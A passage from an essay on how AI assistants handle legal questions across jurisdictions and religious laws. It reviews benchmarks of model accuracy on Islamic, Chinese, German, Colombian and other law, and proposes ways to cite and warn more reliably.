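If he dies without a will, an English court will disregard his religion and give everything to the brother, the opposite of what his school of Islamic law prescribes.

But English law lets him leave his money to almost anyone, so a will can achieve the Hanafi result. He only has to leave the money to his grandfather by name and say who takes it if the grandfather dies first. The court can then enforce this as an ordinary gift without considering Islamic law. Leaving the money "to my heirs under Islamic law" would be much riskier, because the brother could argue for the Maliki rule and claim £90,000. The brother could also ask the court for support from the estate if the man had been maintaining him.

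Islamic jurists generally limit gifts by will to a third of the estate and, in the Sunni schools, don't allow a gift to an heir unless the other heirs agree. A will that only gives heirs the shares the school prescribes shouldn't conflict with the purpose of these limits, but the man may want a scholar to confirm that.

In some countries a will can only partly reconcile religious and state inheritance law. If a Muslim widower in Cologne leaves €300,000, a son and a daughter, Islamic law gives the son twice the daughter's share, so he would receive €200,000 and she would receive €100,000. Without a will, German law would give them €150,000 each. The father can leave them the Islamic shares in a will, because German law guarantees each child only €75,000, half of what they would receive without one.

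If the daughter has left Islam, however, the traditional Sunni rule gives her nothing. Her father can write that into his will too, but she can still claim €75,000 from the estate. Choosing the law of a foreign country whose citizenship he holds may not prevent this claim. According to a summary on Conflict of Laws, German courts can disregard a chosen inheritance law that protects close family less than German law does.

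### Testing models on schools of Islamic law

*IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic, 4,000 of them about Islamic law. In 800 of the law questions, each of the four options was correct according to a different Sunni school, and the question named no school. A model's choices on these questions therefore show which school it defaults to, much as Wang and Suresh's prompts showed which country's law a model assumed.

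The preferences varied by model. Gemini 3 Flash chose each school's answer about equally often, GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time, and models built for Arabic leaned towards the Hanafi school, at 32–33%. Abdelaal and colleagues report that, after they corrected for the number of models tested, only Claude Opus 4.5's preference was statistically significant.

These figures are inconsistent. If GPT-5.1 answered all 800 questions, a share of 35.6% would give a test statistic of at least 48, far above the corrected threshold of about 15. Either the model gave many fewer valid answers or one of the reported numbers is wrong. The suggestion that Gulf texts explain the Hanafi lean is also doubtful, because Saudi Arabia and Qatar mainly follow the Hanbali school.

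A model that splits its answers equally among the four schools, which Abdelaal and colleagues treat as unbiased, could still serve users badly. If a Maliki asked it 100 questions on which the schools differ, about 25 answers would follow the Maliki school and the other 75 would follow the other three, with no label to show which school each answer followed. A model that always gave the Hanafi answer, labelled as such, would be more biased but easier to correct.

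Naming a school of Islamic law in a question helps only if the model knows that school's rule. On the 3,200 questions about Islamic law that had one right answer, Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 72.7%. A recurring mistake was to give the ruling of a school other than the one specified. An earlier test, *FiqhQA*, covered the same four schools in English and Arabic. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025), which introduced the test, found that every model did worse in Arabic. According to *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o, the most accurate model, got 56% of Hanafi questions right but only 37% of Maliki ones.

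Their own benchmark has 718 tasks drawn from 38 legal texts and covers seven schools, three of them Shia. Models had to write their answers instead of choosing from a list. GPT-5, the best of the nine models tested, was fully correct 67.65% of the time and invented or misstated something in 21.25% of its answers. The models did fairly well at explaining the reason behind a rule but badly at listing the exact conditions a text sets. GPT-5 scored only 47% on those lists, even with worked examples in the prompt. A user could easily assume from a fluent explanation that the details are right too.

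Elmahjub and colleagues also asked questions that assumed something false about Islamic law. Six of the nine models accepted the false assumption more than 40% of the time, and the worst did so 86% of the time. If the man in Leicester wrote, "Since Hanafis split it between the grandfather and the brother, how do I word my will?", such a model might draft a will that gives his brother half.

*Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025) reports how seven models did on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about standard Islamic inheritance calculations. o3 and Gemini 2.5 scored above 90%, while four of the other five scored below 50%. Once the heirs are known, the shares follow fixed arithmetic, which suits models that reason step by step.

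The leading models of late 2026 are newer than all of these and probably score higher. But a high score wouldn't show that a model tells the man in Leicester what happens if he dies without a will. He could get a fully accurate account of Hanafi law, make no will, and leave his grandfather with no inheritance.

### Answering within the order the user asks about

An assistant should answer within the legal order the user asks about and then say whether the state enforces that answer. This recommendation does not appear in any source, but it follows from Michaels's point that recognition is always by someone and for some purpose. For the woman in Manchester, the answer could be: "English law lets you remarry now. Under Orthodox Jewish law you still need a *get*, and an English court can't grant one."

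Whether the state recognises a religious rule matters most when people rely on that rule. In *Attorney General v Akhter* (2020), a couple held an Islamic wedding in a London restaurant in 1998 but never registered a civil marriage. They lived as husband and wife for years and had four children. When they separated, the English Court of Appeal held that there was no marriage to dissolve or annul, so the woman couldn't claim the financial orders available to a divorcing wife. If an assistant had told a woman in her position only that her marriage was valid in Islam, it would have been right, but she might have missed the chance to register a civil marriage in time.

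If the user names a religion but no school, the assistant can apply the same test as for an unnamed country: whether the difference would change the answer. All four Sunni schools give a son twice a daughter's share, so the assistant can answer a question about those shares directly. The schools differ on how a grandfather and a brother inherit together, so in that case it needs to ask which school the user follows or give both results.

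A user's name or language is a poor guide to whether religious law is relevant to their question. Suppose someone called Fatma writes in Turkish from Berlin to ask who will inherit from her father. She may be religious, secular or Alevi, and in 1926 Türkiye replaced Islamic inheritance law with a code based on Swiss law. The assistant should ask where her father lives and whether he has made a will, and leave Islamic law out unless she brings it up.

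Under some states' laws, a person's religious community determines which law applies. A Lebanese couple who want a divorce need the law of the religious community that governs their marriage, whatever they now believe. The assistant has to ask about religion, but it can ask for the legal fact by asking, "Which authority registered your marriage?"

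## Stating the content of the chosen law correctly

An assistant can choose the right law and still describe it wrongly, and so can a court. The Munich judge who applies Portuguese law to the Lisbon accident has probably never studied that law and may not be able to read Portuguese.

### How courts learn foreign law

In England each side usually hires an expert on the foreign law, often a lawyer or professor from that country. The experts write reports, the other side's barrister questions them at trial, and the judge decides which one to believe, much as with a disputed fact. This exposes weak claims, but it's expensive, and each expert has an incentive to favour the client who is paying.

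Before 1966, American federal courts worked in a similar way, requiring the parties to plead and prove foreign law like any other fact. This procedure came to seem uncertain and burdensome, according to the Federal Bar Association (2018). *Rule 44.1. Determining Foreign Law*, one of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, still requires a party to give notice that it will rely on foreign law, but the judge may now consider "any relevant material or source", even if neither party submitted it. The judge's conclusion counts as a ruling on law, so an appeals court can reconsider it in full.

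Judges disagree about how to use this freedom. García (2020), in *Lex Incognita No Longer*, refers to "methodological battles" over the rule in the federal appeals court in Chicago. In *Bodum v. La Cafetière* (2010), a dispute about coffee makers and a contract under French law, two of that court's judges preferred English-language books on French law to paid experts, who they thought slanted their evidence. The third, Judge Wood, warned that an American reader can easily miss how one part of French law affects another, or assume that French law mirrors American law. Her warning applies equally to an AI assistant that answers from general reading.

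A court can also ask the foreign country about its law. Under a 1968 European convention, the court can send its question and the facts to an official agency there, and the reply doesn't bind the court. Eichensehr (2019), in *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd*, cites this convention and a similar inter-American one from 1979.

Eichensehr was commenting on a case in which a foreign government volunteered its view. American buyers of vitamin C had sued Chinese producers for fixing prices. The producers answered that Chinese law required it, and China's Ministry of Commerce supported them. An appeals court threw out a $153 million verdict because it considered itself bound by the ministry's account. In 2018 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that view, holding that judges must give a foreign government's account "respectful consideration" but don't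 have to accept it.

Howe's *Opinion analysis* reports that there is no "single formula or rule" for weighing such a statement. Judges should consider how clear and well supported it is, why the government made it, how transparent the legal system is, what authority the official has, and whether the government has said the same before. The ministry had previously said something different, telling the World Trade Organization that it stopped administering vitamin C exports at the end of 2001.

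In *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co*, Clarke (2018) thinks the ministry may have been more truthful to the American court than to the WTO. The producers' expert had argued that binding orders in China can come by telephone, and no search of published law would find those. In 2021 the appeals court weighed the other evidence and still concluded, by two votes to one, that Chinese law had required the price-fixing.

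The Supreme Court's list of factors would also help an assistant decide how far to trust an official source, though no source proposes this. A tax office's guidance on its own rules deserves a lot of weight, more than a statement a ministry makes in a lawsuit its exporters might lose.

### When proof fails

A court has to decide the case even if nobody can establish the foreign law. In England, the claimant then loses unless the presumption of similarity fills the gap, as Lord Leggatt explained in Lady Brownlie's case. An Arkansas man injured in a collision in Saudi Arabia lost in New York because he offered no evidence of Saudi law (*Walton v. Arabian American Oil Co.*, 1956). American courts now more often apply their own law instead, and Switzerland has a statute that does the same.

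An assistant doesn't need a fallback of this kind because it can leave a question open. If it can't find the deposit rule for Sydney, it should say so rather than offer California's.

### The same facts under three laws

*CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can distinguish between the laws of different jurisdictions when the facts stay the same. Its 6,149 questions about Chinese, Californian and German law cover 55 issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law, with seven sets of facts for each issue. In one example, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. In China the contract's validity may depend on whether a guardian ratifies it, in California the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a parent's consent.

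In single-law questions, the model must give the right conclusion under one named law. In combination questions, it must pick the option with the right conclusions for all three laws. In matching questions, it must assign each jurisdiction a conclusion from a pool. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and its last three columns break down the matching questions by jurisdiction.

| Model | Single law | Combination | Matching, all three right | China | California | Germany |
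|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 | 91.8 | 95.3 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 | 79.5 | 89.9 | 94.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 62.7 | 78.0 | 88.1 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 | 47.6 | 46.6 | 50.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 | 45.3 | 42.4 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 | 42.4 | 77.8 | 66.0 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models can recognise the right conclusions but often fail to match each one to its jurisdiction. The answer format may explain part of the gap. The right option in a combination question already states which conclusion belongs to which country, and GPT-5.6 chose it 98.1% of the time. Combination questions are easier because one visibly wrong conclusion rules out an option, but that hardly seems enough to explain a 54-point fall.

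GPT-5.6's errors also don't look like confusion between laws, because a model that mixed up two countries would still get the third one right. GPT-5.6 got China right in 47.6% of the matching questions and all three countries right in 43.7%, so it rarely got China right and another country wrong. If its errors for the three countries had been independent, it would have got all three right only about 11% of the time. A model that misread the instructions or gave answers the scoring software couldn't read would be expected to fail whole questions at once. Llama 3.3, a much older model, beat GPT-5.6 by 31 points on California. But the published results don't separate unreadable answers from wrong ones, so this explanation is an inference.

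Yang and colleagues kept a question only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the same answer and cited authorities consistent with the official sources. Legal reviewers then checked the remaining questions. Requiring agreement removed questions on which strong models disagree, which are probably the harder ones, so the scores near 100% overstate how well models would do on unselected questions. It also makes the low matching scores harder to explain. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got fewer than half of the matching questions right, although their predecessors had agreed on all of them, and a loss of legal knowledge between versions is unlikely to account for that many errors.

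The citation scores look like a more serious problem. The measure, Citation-F1, runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model cites the wrong provisions or omits the right ones.

| Model | Single law | Combination | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.6 | 52.1 | 51.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 67.9 | 46.5 | 50.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 60.0 | 39.3 | 18.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.1 | 49.7 | 24.4 |

Gemini answered all the single-law questions correctly but scored only 46.1 for its citations. A user who looked up its sources would often have found the wrong provision, or only some of the right ones.

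Multiple-choice tests like these generally make models look better than they are. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions and 737 questions that required a written answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right, but on the written ones no model scored above 0.451 out of 1 for agreement with an expert's answer. That score includes partial credit, so it isn't the share of answers that were right. Only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct.

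The models that gave the most relevant answers weren't the most accurate. Qwen2.5 72B had the highest score for relevance but one of the lowest for correctness, so someone who judges an answer by whether it addresses the question would trust the wrong model.

### Accuracy depends on the place

Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, rewrote 100 Reddit requests for legal advice to remove any clues to location. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to answer each one for Los Angeles, London and Sydney, name the relevant law and summarise it. Two lawyers compared the 900 summaries with the actual provisions.

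| Place | Any error | Major error |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

Many of the minor errors would not have hurt a user. One answer for Los Angeles correctly gave the 21-day deadline for returning a deposit but cited subsection (g)(1) instead of (h)(1). Major errors were nearly twice as common for Sydney as for Los Angeles. When the models made errors, they usually cited a real statute but got the section or its content wrong. They almost never invented a whole statute.

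Curran and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on more text about California, which has 39 million people, than about New South Wales, which has 8 million. Results within Australia fit this. Errors appeared in 39% of the answers that cited the federal employment statute and in all 32 that cited the state's tenancy statute. How a jurisdiction organises its law could also matter. The answers for Los Angeles drew on 37 different laws and those for London on 78, so there were fewer laws to confuse in California. The study didn't test either explanation, and its models date from 2024.

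Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, found an even larger gap after asking three freely available models which article of a data protection law covers a given subject. The models got 94–100% right for the EU's GDPR but only 7–40% for the Saudi law. Asking in English instead of Arabic made little difference. Wang and Suresh found that language affects which country's law a model assumes, but switching to English doesn't seem to help once the question names the law. Usage limits cut the test short, so Gemini 2.5 Flash gave only 55 answers.

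The models did worst on rules that aren't in the Saudi statute. The 72-hour deadline for reporting a data leak, for example, is in the implementing regulations. On questions of this type, six of nine answers attributed the rule to an article of the statute.

Newer models probably know more law than any of these, but they don't always hallucinate fewer citations. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research on eight generations of ChatGPT models in which GPT-5.1 hallucinated citations more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024.

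### False equivalents

A correct translation can still mislead, because the same word can name different institutions in two legal systems. In the United States a notary public mainly checks identities and witnesses signatures, while in much of Latin America a *notario público* is a highly qualified lawyer who draws up deeds. Some American notaries have used the Spanish title to sell immigrants legal help they weren't qualified to give, and states including Texas and California forbid notaries to translate their title that way.

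False equivalents also occur in answers about French law. In *Open French Law RAG*, Mukk, Queffelec and Cargnelutti tested GPT-4 and Llama 2 on ten questions an American might ask, such as whether a cow can be real estate. Most answers were no, because French law generally treats animals as movable property. But a cow that a farm needs for its work can be *immeuble par destination*, which brings it under the rules for real estate when someone sells or inherits the farm. An American who knows what "real estate" means at home would have no reason to doubt the wrong answer.

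In another answer, GPT-4 translated *arrêté ministériel* as "decree". "Ministerial order" would be better, because France also has a *décret*, a higher-ranking act of the president or prime minister. A reader who relied on GPT-4's translation would look for the wrong kind of document.

The problem can arise even when no word needs translating. French and English law both use the word "domicile" but define it differently. The widow who spent most of each year in Nice but meant to return to Bristol could be domiciled in England under English law, while the French civil code places a person's domicile at their principal establishment. If a French form asks for her *domicile*, an assistant that relies on the English definition may tell her to write the wrong country.

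Equivalent institutions sometimes have different names. Some American states let unemployed people keep their benefits while they start a business, and usually call this "self-employment assistance". Minnesota calls its version CLIMB, so a search for the usual name could miss it.

An assistant can avoid many of these errors by keeping the original term and explaining what the institution does, for example "an *arrêté*, an order made by a minister or a local authority". This also gives the user the right word to search for.

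### What search repairs

Mukk and colleagues asked their questions about French law in English and in French, with and without a document search (retrieval-augmented generation). The search tool picked the four closest excerpts from more than 800,000 articles of French law. Each condition produced 40 answers.

| Result | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Contained something invented | 23 | 13 |
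| Completely accurate | 2 | 6 |
| Inaccurate | 3 | 7 |
| Logically coherent | 35 | 28 |

The models invented less when they used search, but they also made new mistakes because 114 of the 160 excerpts were irrelevant. For a question about environmental principles, the tool found a decree on wine and an order about a recruitment exam for forensic police. The models also misjudged where and when rules applied. Asked about building a house within a kilometre of the coast, they relied on rules for lakes, rules for France's overseas territories and a provision that had expired at the end of 2016. The test dates from autumn 2023, and both models and search tools have improved a lot since.

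The pattern still appears in newer work. According to *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), systems with search tend to cite real documents that are out of date or incomplete, whereas older systems invented documents. These errors can be harder to notice because a user who checks will find that the document exists. In the Canadian test *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), 4% of the errors flagged by an automatic judge were answers that cited a document but mistook its jurisdiction, although more than half of all flagged errors were false alarms.

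Answers to questions about several jurisdictions are harder to find. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three legal research products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on 200 American questions. The AI products scored 74–78% overall and the lawyers 69%. On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores were 14 points lower on average, and only ChatGPT did as well as usual. Fourteen questions are too few for firm conclusions. The prompts told participants which jurisdictions to search, so the test didn't measure whether they could identify which jurisdiction's law applied. One prompt mistakenly named the wrong jurisdiction. The lawyers and three of the four AI products noticed, and answered under the right law.

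One question in the same test was how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application for financial assistance. The reference answer, correct as of March 2025, was three, with a note that Colorado's law would end on 1 July. Vals AI collected the answers in July, so ChatGPT was right to count two.

Specialised tools can do better. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested legal research tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the American states. Westlaw AI got 58% right and Lexis+ AI 64%, while STARA, which some of the same researchers had built, got 83%. Before a model judges whether a provision is relevant, STARA adds the definitions and cross-references that the provision depends on.

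The reference answers came from a survey that government lawyers spend more than six months compiling, but it had missed relevant laws or programmes in five states, including Minnesota. After Afane and colleagues corrected such omissions, STARA's score rose to 92%. They didn't recheck the commercial tools' errors in the same way, so the 92% isn't comparable with the other two scores. Still, the omissions are a good reason to give an official summary respectful consideration and then read the statute.

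Searching each jurisdiction separately may also help. *Navigating Global AI Regulation* (2026) describes a tool that answered a question about Egypt and India almost entirely from Egyptian documents, though its collection included two Indian ones. A single search returns the passages most similar to the question, and these can all come from one country. The suggested remedy is to run one search per country and compare the results.

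### Dated sources and useful warnings

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if its citation is real and the source supports the claim in the relevant jurisdiction, on the relevant date and before the relevant court. An assistant could apply this by attaching a dated source from the named jurisdiction to each claim the user might act on. It could tell the tenant from Brooklyn, "Section 7-108 of New York's General Obligations Law gives your landlord 14 days from the day you moved out. I checked the state's published text on 5 December 2026." If the user asks about something that happened in 2022, the assistant needs the version of the law in force then.

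Alrajeh recommends checking every cited article number against the official text before the user sees the citation. Checking only that the article exists would miss most of the errors in that study, because when the models were wrong they usually cited a real article on another subject. The software has to compare the article's content with the claim, or at least show the user the text.

Assistants should also express less confidence where they know the law less well, but a model's stated confidence is a poor measure of its accuracy. In Alrajeh's test, 91% of the wrong citations came with a stated confidence of at least 0.8. Asking the model the same question several times and checking whether its answers agree works better. Curran and colleagues asked each model each question ten times and found fewer errors where more of the ten answers were identical, although the link was weaker for GPT-4o.

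Agreement between different models is less reassuring. On the Colombian multiple-choice questions, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. So an assistant can warn the user when models disagree, but it shouldn't take their agreement as proof that an answer is right.

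The best guide to when an assistant should warn users would be its measured accuracy for each jurisdiction and subject. If a developer's tests show that its model often gets New South Wales tenancy law wrong, the assistant can tell a tenant in Sydney so and link to the statute. Adding "consult a lawyer" to every answer would give tenants in Los Angeles and Sydney the same warning, even though their risks of getting a wrong answer differ.

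A warning is also more useful if it identifies the doubtful part. Suppose a company in Riyadh asks which article of the data protection law sets the deadline for reporting a leak. The assistant could reply, "The deadline is 72 hours, but it's in the implementing regulations, not the law itself. I couldn't open the current Arabic text, so I'd check the article number before citing it."
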